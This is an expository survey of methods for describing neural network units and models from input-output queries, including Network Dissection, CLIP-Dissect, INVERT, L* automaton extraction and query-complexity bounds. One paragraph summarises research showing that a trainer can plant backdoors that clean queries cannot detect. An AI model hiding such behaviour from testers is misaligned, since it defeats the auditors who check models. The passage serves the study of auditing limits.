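# Describing black-box model behaviour from input-output queries: methods and what they recover

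## What it means to describe a model from its inputs and outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets by repeatedly correcting them on data. No programmer writes the rules the network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work out what it does after training. In the field's early years, people mostly did this by hand, one component at a time. Programs now do much of the work by running the network, or one piece of it, on many inputs, recording the outputs, and returning a short description of the pattern. The description may be a single word such as "lamp", a line of code, or a sentence written by a language model.

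Such accounts have practical uses. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) generated sentences describing the components of image classifiers. They used these descriptions to find components that still responded to human faces after training on pictures with blurred faces, and to make another classifier more robust by deleting components that reacted to stray text in the images. Both uses depend on each description being true of its component, and the only evidence for it is the inputs tried and the outputs observed.

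### Black boxes, units and queries

A *black box* is a function that an investigator can run on inputs but cannot inspect. A *query* is one input together with the output it returns. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, the investigator of a model $f$ has only the pairs $(x, f(x))$ for a finite set of inputs $x$. A *description* is the account of $f$ that a method returns. It can draw only on those pairs and what the method already contains: a list of concepts, a programming language, or a language model's general knowledge.

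Whether something counts as a black box depends on which function the investigator is describing. The function may be a whole chatbot, which takes in text and returns text, or a single neuron inside it, whose output is an activation, a number that measures how strongly the neuron responds. Reading that number requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can reach a commercial model only through its text interface cannot run a neuron-labelling method on it. The method is still black-box with respect to the neuron, because it ignores the weights that feed the neuron and how later layers use its activation. A *white-box method* uses weights, gradients or internal activations other than the output being described.

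A *unit* is a component of a network with its own output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly as any function of the network's inputs that returns one number. This includes a neuron, a weighted combination of neurons (a "direction"), and a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of components that are ideally easier to interpret. The definition excludes attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, because a head does not return a single number. Even a neuron in a language model produces one value for every token (a word or piece of a word), so an investigator who wants one number per text has to average the values or take the largest, and this choice partly determines what the description will be about.

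The definition also allows the black box to be biological. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) define their target as any function from text to a number, and apply the same procedure to components of a language model and to fitted models of small regions of the human brain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to visual neurons in monkeys, using a "digital twin", a computer model of the recorded cells, to help generate and check hypotheses.

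### Four steps

Every method in this family does the same four things, though some hardly bother with the last:

1. choose inputs;
2. run the black box and record its outputs;
3. produce a description;
4. score the description.

For example, Singh and colleagues extract every distinct three-word phrase from a body of text, run the function on each, and rank the phrases by output. A language model (GPT-3, in their experiments) reads 30 phrases drawn at random from the top 50 and proposes five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, the model then writes 20 new sentences, half on the proposed topic and half not. They run the function on these sentences too, and select the candidate whose on-topic sentences raise the output most.

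Step one does more to shape the result than its plainness suggests. Most methods start from a *probing dataset*, a fixed collection of inputs on which they record a unit's activations, and then keep only the *exemplars*, inputs selected to show what the unit does. Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplars of unit $i$ as the set

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$ and $\eta_i$ is a threshold. In practice they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and keep 15 images. Everything the unit does below the threshold drops out of sight. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which describes what produces the largest responses and leaves the rest of the function's behaviour alone. The probing dataset also bounds what a method can find: a collection of phrases with no mathematics in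 it will hardly lead to the description "mathematics". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects to exemplars on a different ground. A unit may have no well-defined job at all, and its most active inputs will still look like evidence of one to a method that expects to find one.

One remedy is to sample the whole range of activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, adds a band of documents that do not activate it, and shows a language model snippets from across the bands. The model writes a description of at most 20 words. To score the description, a model uses it to predict which band each of 50 documents came from. The documents used for scoring need to be separate from those used for writing the description. Oikarinen and colleagues make this a general requirement, because otherwise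 a description can score well by fitting accidental details of the examples it was based on.

Exemplars also mislead when a unit is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that fires for dog faces and for cupcakes, and their method's description missed the cupcakes. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring that both concepts produce large activations and that changing those activations also alter the model's behaviour on both. A black-box method can check the first part but not the second, which requires intervening inside the network. Researchers don't yet know why polysemantic units arise. A popular hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so features must share neurons. The survey treats this as unproven and cites work in which polysemantic neurons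 appeared without any such shortage. The cause makes little difference to a method that returns one short phrase. Singh and colleagues assume that a concise description exists, which they say excludes functions that respond to an incoherent set of inputs.

### One function, four descriptions

The families of methods differ mainly in who chooses the inputs and in what form the description takes.

| Family | Who chooses the inputs | Form of the description |
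|---|---|---|
| Label retrieval | The researchers, through a probing dataset | An entry from a list of concepts fixed in advance |
| Program synthesis | Usually the researchers | A formula or program found by search |
| Learned interpreter | The researchers, or a fixed selection rule | Free text from a model that reads the examples |
| Interpretability agent | The agent, a language model, as it goes along | Free text or code, after rounds of testing |

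A function from *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions whose rules the experimenters know, illustrates the differences. It takes the name of a country and returns its capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Japan gives Tokyo, Mexico gives Mexico City, and Peru gives "undefined". Inputs that are not countries, such as "bicycle", also give "undefined". The South American countries are a *local exception*, a small part of the input range where a function departs from its general rule.

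A label retriever for this task would hold a list of candidate relations ("country to capital", "country to official language", "river to length") and return the one that best matched the recorded outputs. This adapts the classic systems, which label image units with visual concepts. Here, it would return "country to capital". If it had queried every country and the model had failed on all the South American ones, it would still return that label, with a slightly lower match. It could return the exception only if someone who already suspected it had put "country to capital, except in South America" on the list.

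Program synthesis has no such difficulty, provided that its language contains the right pieces. Given a function for looking up capitals, another for looking up continents, and an if-then construct, the search can reach the exact rule:

```
if continent(x) == "South America": return "undefined"
else: return capital(x)
```

Without the continent function, it could still list the South American countries by name, but the program would be much longer. Search procedures are generally set up to favour short programs, and a procedure that allows a few errors may well drop the clause when only one or two of its queries involved South American countries.

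A learned interpreter writes free text, so it can describe any exception a person could put into words, but it lacks evidence. In the fixed-example condition of Schwettmann and colleagues, the interpreter sees ten inputs, of which two relate to the function and eight are distractors. Suppose the function maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. If the two relevant inputs were drawn at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, 12 of which are in South America, both would be outside South America about 88 per cent of the time. The reasonable description would then be "maps countries to their capitals". If one of the two were Peru, the interpreter would see one capital and nine cases of "undefined". It might guess that the function covers only Asia, or only large economies, or that Peru is a glitch, but it could not check.

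An interpretability agent that finds the rule fails for Peru can try Chile, Bolivia and Brazil, then Panama and Mexico, to find where the failures stop, and record the boundary. But it first has to come across a South American country or choose to test one. Although the benchmark's prompt included an instruction to report any region where the rule broke down, almost all the descriptions left it out. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to limited sampling.

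### Three senses of recovering the behaviour

When researchers say that a method "recovers" a function's behaviour, they may mean that the description predicts the function's outputs on new inputs, names the rule, or identifies the internal mechanism that produces the outputs.

Prediction is the most modest of these goals and the easiest to test. Oikarinen and colleagues base their account of explanation on it, defining the goal as a human-readable approximation of the mapping from inputs to a unit's activation. A description that predicts outputs well usually names the rule too, but a description can do either without the other. "Maps countries to their capitals" gives the right output for about 94 per cent of UN members, but it is the wrong rule. A table with a row for each of the 193 members would predict every output without stating a rule.

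Input-output pairs are direct evidence about a model's future outputs and the rule relating its inputs to its outputs, but only indirect evidence about its mechanism. They can rule out a proposed mechanism that would have produced different outputs, but they cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. For example, Schwettmann and colleagues implemented the country function by giving a language model written instructions, and queries could not distinguish this from a database lookup that returned the same answers.

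Ordinary trained networks can also have the same outputs but different internals. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated one layer of an image classifier so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. Adjusting the next layer to match leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, but the rotation reduced the number of distinct visual concepts that matched some unit in the layer by 80 per cent. Querying the individual units would reveal this change, but querying the whole model could not.

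Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give a sharper example. They trained small networks to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, the way a clock adds hours modulo 12. Both of the solutions they compare place the numbers around a circle. A "Clock" network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. A "Pizza" network averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. For each possible answer $c$ a network computes a score, its logit, and picks the highest. For a single circle the two formulas are

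$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $w$ is a constant that fixes the spacing around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not involve $c$, so (unless it is zero) it leaves the winning answer alone. If the black box returns only its answer, then wherever both networks are right no query can separate them. If it returns the logits, a difference appears, because the Pizza network's score for the correct answer varies with the distance between $a$ and $b$. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence on that distance, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock. So a richer output can rule out a mechanism, at least for someone who already has both formulas in hand. Their other test compared gradients, which takes a white-box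 method.

It is debatable how different the two mechanisms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical way of identifying a number from several of its remainders. At that level of abstraction, both networks use the same algorithm.

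White-box access, where every weight is visible, does not settle the question of mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly. More than one algorithm also passed the standard causal test, in which the experimenter changes internal values and checks that the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. These are toy networks, and larger ones may constrain the answer differently.

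## What queries can and cannot determine in principle

Even an investigator who only wants to predict a network's outputs, not explain its mechanism, can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Every description therefore extends a pattern from tested inputs to untested ones. In simple cases, there are exact formulas for how often this extrapolation fails.

### Random queries and even grids

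Suppose a function follows one rule except on a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs, and an investigator draws $n$ inputs independently at random. Each draw misses the exception with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If an exception covers 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random queries will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and 299 are needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. The function that returns capitals, but "undefined" for South American countries, has an exception covering 12 countries out of 193, so the same chance takes 47 random queries. An investigator who saw one "undefined" would still have to work out which other countries the exception covers.

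Evenly spaced queries can find an exception with far fewer queries than random ones. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 255 and behaves differently on five consecutive numbers somewhere in that range. Random querying needs about 152 queries for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one of the five. Querying every fifth number from 0 to 255 takes 52 queries and always hits one.

The grid needs fewer queries because the exception is known to be one unbroken stretch at least five wide. If the exception were instead every number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, the same grid would miss all of them, though they make up a fifth of the range. Fourteen random queries would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs (three inputs of this kind need 52³, or 140,608, points), and text has no obvious scale along which to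 space the queries.

### Choosing from a finite list of rules

Many methods start with a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, such as a set of labels or all programs up to a certain length. A query that returns yes or no is not guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates. Singling out one candidate therefore takes at least $\log_2 |H|$ queries in the worst case, where $|H|$ is the number of candidates in the set. For a million candidates, that is 20 queries.

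Whether 20 queries are enough depends on the candidate rules. Suppose the million rules all have the form "yes if the number is at least $t$", with a different $t$ for each. Starting in the middle and halving the range each time finds $t$ in 20 queries. Now suppose each rule says "yes for the number $t$ and no for everything else". A "no" then removes only one candidate, so the search can take 999,999 queries. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proves results of this kind by imagining an adversary who has not chosen a rule in advance. The adversary answers "no" as long as at least two candidates remain, so all the answers fit at least one rule on the list.

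Random queries need no clever choice, and there is a general bound on how many are enough. A candidate that disagrees with the black box on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $n$ random queries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ (here $e$ is the constant 2.718...). The chance that any such candidate on the list passes is then at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below a chosen failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to take

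$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With a million candidates and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this gives 337 queries. The investigator can then be 95 per cent confident that every candidate that matches all the answers agrees with the black box on at least 95 per cent of inputs. Increasing the list to a billion candidates raises the number of queries only to 475.

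But the guarantee covers only a share of inputs, drawn in the same way as the queries. If the true rule outputs "yes" for only one number in a million, a rule that always outputs "no" easily meets the 95 per cent standard while missing every "yes". This is why approximate identification can take few queries even for a class of rules that is infeasible to identify exactly.

Both calculations also assume that the true rule is on the list. Without that assumption, the 20 well-chosen queries still leave one candidate, but the investigator has no evidence that it is right. The 337 random queries are safer because, if every candidate is wrong on more than 5 per cent of inputs, probably none survives, and the empty list shows the investigator that the true rule is missing. A method that always returns the best match, however imperfect, does not give this warning.

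### Membership and equivalence queries

So far every query has been about a single input. Angluin calls this a *membership query* because its one-bit answer shows whether the input belongs to the set that the function accepts. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed description of the whole function is correct. If it is not, the reply includes a counterexample, an input on which the description and the function disagree.

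Angluin illustrates the difference between membership and equivalence queries with poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner gives two particular hands and is told whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose the description "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A possible counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the description even though the first hand loses.

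Equivalence queries can be enormously more informative. In the example where the function says yes to one number in a million, an investigator can propose "always no", and the counterexample is the number itself. One query has replaced 999,999. (The proposal does have to be allowed even though it is not on the list of candidates.)

Unfortunately, running a neural network answers only membership queries. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposed description on random inputs and accept it if no disagreement turns up. For the $i$-th proposal the number of tests is

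$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right),$$

which, with both error allowances at 0.05, comes to 74 tests for the first proposal and 88 for the second. The number rises because each proposal is another opportunity to accept something wrong, and the total risk has to stay below $\delta$. What comes out is an approximate guarantee of the kind described above, with the same blindness to rare exceptions.

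### The L* algorithm on a three-state machine

Angluin's L* algorithm uses both kinds of query to learn a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves between states according to each letter, and accepts or rejects the word depending on the state it ends in. The set of words it accepts is a *regular language*.

Suppose the hidden automaton reads words made of the letters a and b, and accepts a word if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The steps below follow the version of L* in the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

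1. The algorithm queries the empty word, "a" and "b". All three answers are no. Nothing yet distinguishes one word from another, so it proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "bb", which the hidden automaton accepts.
3. The proposal treated "b" as equivalent to the empty word. But adding another b gives "bb" in one case (yes) and "b" in the other (no), so "b" needs a state of its own. The algorithm keeps "add b" as a test to apply to every word.
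4. It fills in a table of answers. The row for "bb" matches neither existing state, so "bb" becomes a third one. After that, adding any letter to any of the three words gives a row that is already there.

| Word | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted after adding b? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | 1 |
| b | no | yes | 2 |
| bb | yes | no | 3 |
| a | no | no | 1 |
| ba | no | yes | 2 |
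| bba | yes | no | 3 |
| bbb | no | no | 1 |

The table now determines the automaton. The letter a never changes the state, the letter b moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and state 3 accepts. A second equivalence query confirms it. The whole run takes two equivalence queries and the answers for 11 different words.

If the smallest automaton for the language has $m$ states, the alphabet has $k$ letters and the longest counterexample has $n$ letters, L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 n$ membership queries. This is efficient for small alphabets. If each of 50,000 tokens counted as a letter, the bound for a three-state automaton would be about 450,000 membership queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses very large and even infinite alphabets by learning from recorded runs instead.

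Before the counterexample in step 2, "reject everything" fitted all three words tried, and an algorithm with no way to check that proposal might have stopped there. Software testers have a partial solution, the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes and generalises. The W-method generates a finite set of test words from a proposed automaton. If the black box passes them all and has no more states than the proposal, the two are certain to agree on every word. Nobody knows the number of states in a trained network, so the limit on states is again an assumption about the list of candidates.

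### Extracting automata from neural networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers (its hidden state) after each symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran L* on trained recurrent networks. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they built a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state, then searched for words on which the two automata gave different answers. When they found one, they ran the network on it to see which automaton was wrong. If it was L*'s automaton, the word was a counterexample. If it was the rough automaton, they split one of its regions and searched again.

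This makes Weiss and colleagues' equivalence check a white-box method, even though the automaton it produces describes only inputs and outputs. The check is also approximate because, as they point out, the two automata can match each other while both differ from the network.

The method worked very well on easy languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages over the symbols 0 and 1, taking under two seconds each time. It recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages.

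They also compared the hidden-state search with random testing, using two networks trained to recognise strings of letters and brackets in which every bracket has a partner. The automata extracted with random testing matched the networks on 87 and 94 per cent of the training strings, and handled brackets nested only two or three deep. Those extracted with the hidden-state search matched both networks on 99.98 per cent and handled nesting eight deep. Random strings hardly ever contain deeply nested, balanced brackets, so random testing seldom reaches the cases where an automaton that handles only shallow nesting fails. The hidden-state search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, even though it had classified all of its some 44,000 training strings correctly.

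Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the extraction did not produce a usable description of this network either. One automaton it generated had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set.

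*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes a later method that does not use hidden states and that won a competition for extracting simple models from networks. From one network, the method extracted an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on the competition's validation data. At that rate, a random tester would need around 1.5 million queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. Yet a stronger search found many counterexamples, and accounting for them made the automaton much larger. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly. If so, the small automaton may describe the intended rule better than the larger one does, but the network less accurately. In another network they found no meaningful structure, and searching for longer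 did not make the automaton more accurate.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore builds a continuous-state model that imitates the transformer, then runs L* on the imitation. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the intermediate model unnecessary. They use the activations just before the transformer's output as its state, and adapt the method of Weiss and colleagues to small single-layer transformers. They usually recovered the intended automaton when the transformer had learned its language well.

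On Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones, the transformers handled short strings but failed on long ones. The extraction still returned the correct automaton for Parity in two of three runs. Averaged over the three runs, though, the extracted automata matched the transformers' outputs only about half the time on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. The search starts with the shortest strings, where the transformers did match Parity, so it can stop before reaching the lengths where they don't.

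In a separate experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belonged to the language. For the language of strings made entirely of ones, the transformers never learned that a zero should lead to permanent rejection. The extracted automata also lacked this rule and matched the transformers perfectly on the test strings, so they described what the transformers did, even though the experimenters had wanted them to learn something else.

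da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, show how badly an assumption about the class of rules can mislead. They extended an extraction method that looks for grammars of nested brackets. The original method assumes that the model accepts only properly matched strings, so it records "no" for any ill-matched string without running the model. They replaced its white-box equivalence check with random testing, using Angluin's formula, and applied it to a transformer that had been trained on balanced brackets. After 136 membership queries it returned exactly the right two-rule grammar.

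They then ran the transformer on ill-matched strings. In a version of the method that uses earlier answers to choose later queries, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such strings. These strings were not a random sample, so the figures do not estimate how often it accepts ill-matched strings in general, but they do show that the grammar is wrong as a description of the model. The grammar matched the transformer on the well-matched strings they sampled, and its agreement on other strings was an assumption of the method.

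### The worst case

Automata can be learned efficiently because their structure lets the answer for one word constrain the answers for many others. Without such structure, the only way to certify that a function returns "no" on every input is to query every input. A function of 20 binary variables has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Even if the first 1,048,575 queries all return "no", the remaining input could still return "yes". Choosing the queries cleverly cannot reduce the number needed, because a "no" for one input gives no information about any other.

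At a thousand queries a second, this would take about 17 minutes. With 60 binary inputs it would take more than 36 million years.

Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, but this does little to rule out a single exceptional input. Adriaensen and Maene cite evidence that transformers favour functions whose output seldom changes when one bit of the input flips, and a function that is constant except at one input fits that description.

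Computing time also limits what queries can determine. Logical formulas of moderate length form a finite class, so by the sampling bound a manageable number of queries will eliminate the bad candidates, but finding a candidate that survives may still take too long. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, show that if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they appear, no efficient method can learn to predict every such formula, even from queries it chooses itself. The same holds for some simple circuits built from threshold units, which are similar to artificial neurons.

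*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a classifier can hide a behaviour in it that no tester with realistic computing resources can detect by querying it. This is possible for any model. For certain training algorithms, access to the weights and the training data does not help the tester either. An investigator who has no reason to trust whoever trained a model therefore cannot rule out such behaviour with any practical number of clean queries. The result does not imply that ordinary training produces it.

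## Choosing a label from a fixed list

Label retrieval describes a unit in a trained network by choosing from a finite list of concepts. Researchers write the list, record how the unit responds to every image in a probing dataset, and return the concept that best matches the responses. Units hardly ever match a human concept exactly, so the result depends heavily on how a method scores partial matches.

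### Network Dissection

Network Dissection scores the match between a unit and a concept by area. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes it as perhaps the first automated method for describing in words what single vision neurons do. Bau and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the whole image and returns an activation map, a grid with one number per position. Their probing dataset, Broden, merges several collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For most concepts it includes *segmentation masks*, which mark the pixels that belong to the concept.

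The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run the network on every image and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel above the level from step 2 as active.
5. Compare the active pixels with the mask of each concept, across all the images together.
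6. Return the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. It divides the number of pixels that the unit and the concept share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where unit $k$ is active, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that belongs to concept $c$. An IoU of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the two sets are identical.

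Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels. Buildings cover 3,000 pixels, and 600 of the unit's active pixels are on buildings, so the union is 3,400 pixels and the IoU is 600/3,400 = 0.18. Windows cover 500 pixels, and 400 of the unit's active pixels are on windows, so the IoU is 400/1,100 = 0.36. The unit gets the label "window", even though more of its active pixels are on buildings.

IoU also penalises very common concepts. Each unit is active on about 0.5 per cent of pixels, whatever it responds to. If a colour covered 12.5 per cent of the dataset, a unit that responded only to that colour would score at most 0.5/12.5 = 0.04 and get no label.

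Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to four image network architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They also asked people to check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 256 units, and raters had accepted a human-written description for 194 of them. Raters then looked at 15 images for each of these 194 units, with the active regions highlighted. They accepted Network Dissection's label for 71 per cent of the units (about 138, or 54 per cent of the layer), and accepted the human descriptions 91 per cent of the time.

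The labels were much worse in the first layer, where raters accepted 37 per cent of those given to the 57 units (out of 96) that people could interpret. Even in the last layer, raters accepted only 39 per cent of the texture labels, compared with 75 per cent of the object labels (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*).

Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a network trained to outline concepts in new images. This extended the list to 1,825 concepts. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, they found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. However, the segmentation model's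 outlines are rough, with an average IoU of only 23 per cent on objects.

A label with a low score can still be useful. One of the 512 units matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, and the network's training labels included airfields and runways but not aeroplanes. Yet a simple threshold on this unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from the other classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

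### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without masks altogether. They rely on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. The method has three steps:

1. For every image $i$ in the probing dataset and every concept $j$ on the list, compute $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$, the similarity between CLIP's numbers for the image and for the concept's name. This gives a table with one column per concept.
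2. Run the network under study on the same images and average each activation map, so that each unit also has a column with one number per image.
3. Compare the unit's column with each concept's column, and return the concept that matches best.

The choice of matching function in step 3 greatly affects how many labels are correct. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the right label is known because each output unit stands for one class. Using the 1,000 class names as the list, they labelled 15.9 per cent of the units correctly with cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two columns of numbers, and 95 per cent with their own function, SoftWPMI. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

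SoftWPMI uses only the unit's 100 most active images. The score of a concept $t$ is

$$\sum_{x} \log\bigl(1 + w_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \log p(t).$$

The weight $w_x$ falls from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The term $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to concept $t$, among those on the list, for image $x$. The term $p(t)$ measures how well the concept fits the top images of the layer's units on average. Subtracting its logarithm penalises concepts that would suit almost any unit.

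Because CLIP accepts any text, adding a concept means adding a line to a text file. Oikarinen and Weng normally use the 20,000 most common English words. With that list, they labelled units in five layers of the ResNet-50 and of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Two evaluators compared the labels of 500 randomly chosen units with the ten images that most activated each unit, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The average score was 0.655.

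The method gives every unit a label, so Oikarinen and Weng used these ratings to set a cutoff for which labels to trust. They chose the lowest matching score above which the average rating was at least 0.75. By that standard, 77.8 per cent of the units in the ResNet-50 and 69.7 per cent in the ResNet-18 have a simple description. These descriptions cover only the units' strongest responses. When they sampled more widely, from the top 1 or 5 per cent of images, many images were only loosely related to the label, even for the units that seemed easiest to interpret.

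Giving up masks also has a drawback, because CLIP scores the whole image and does not show which part of it activated the unit. In the first layer of another network, CLIP-Dissect labelled a unit "underwater" when it probably responded to blue, and another "zebra" when it probably responded to stripes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) is meant to correct such errors by adding images that resemble a unit's exemplars but activate it only weakly. If an underwater photograph with little blue in it barely activated the first unit, that would count against the label "underwater".

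CLIP also limits the method, because it may work poorly on specialised images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) follows the same procedure but replaces CLIP with an image-text model for mammograms.

### Ranking whole images

A third method, INVERT, needs people to label which concepts an image contains, but not where they are. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) score a label by pairing every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't. The score, called the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more. Suppose three pictures of boats give activations of 9, 7 and 3, and two pictures without boats give 5 and 1. The boat picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC for "boat" is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that ignores boats scores about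 0.5.

Only the order of the activations affects the AUC, so the method needs no threshold and takes weak responses into account along with strong ones. In their main experiments, Bykov and colleagues use 50,000 ImageNet images and 1,473 labels: the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck". (INVERT can also join labels with "and", "or" and "not", which makes it a simple kind of formula search.)

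Output units provide a common test for all three methods. The table shows how often each one found the correct class name.

| Network | Training images | Output units | Network Dissection | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Places365 (scenes) | 267 | 43.8% | CLIP-Dissect: 58.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | not tested | CLIP-Dissect: 95.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 19.2% | INVERT: 73.2% |
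| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 1,000 | 19.7% | INVERT: 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 19.1% | INVERT: 86.9% |

The test puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because a classifier's output unit gives one number for the whole image, not a detailed map that can be compared with a mask. For the ImageNet networks, Bykov and colleagues also had to make the masks from rectangular boxes drawn around objects. They also tested two segmentation networks, whose output units do return maps, and the gap between Network Dissection and INVERT almost disappeared. Network Dissection labelled about 95 per cent of the units correctly in both networks, while INVERT labelled 99 per cent correctly in one and 95 per cent in the other.

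All these tests also put the right answer on the list. Nobody can arrange that for a hidden unit, whose function is unknown.

### Three sources of wrong labels

A label can be wrong because the right concept is not on the list. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on output units by changing the list while keeping the images the same. They measured how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. A longer list helps, but a list of single words leaves out multi-word names such as "great white heron".

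Network Dissection gives some warning of this problem, because a unit whose concept is missing from the list will often score below 0.04 and stay unlabelled. But a unit that matches no human concept also stays unlabelled, and the score does not distinguish the two cases. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed list. A language model proposes concepts, an image generator makes images of them, and the unit's responses guide the next proposals.

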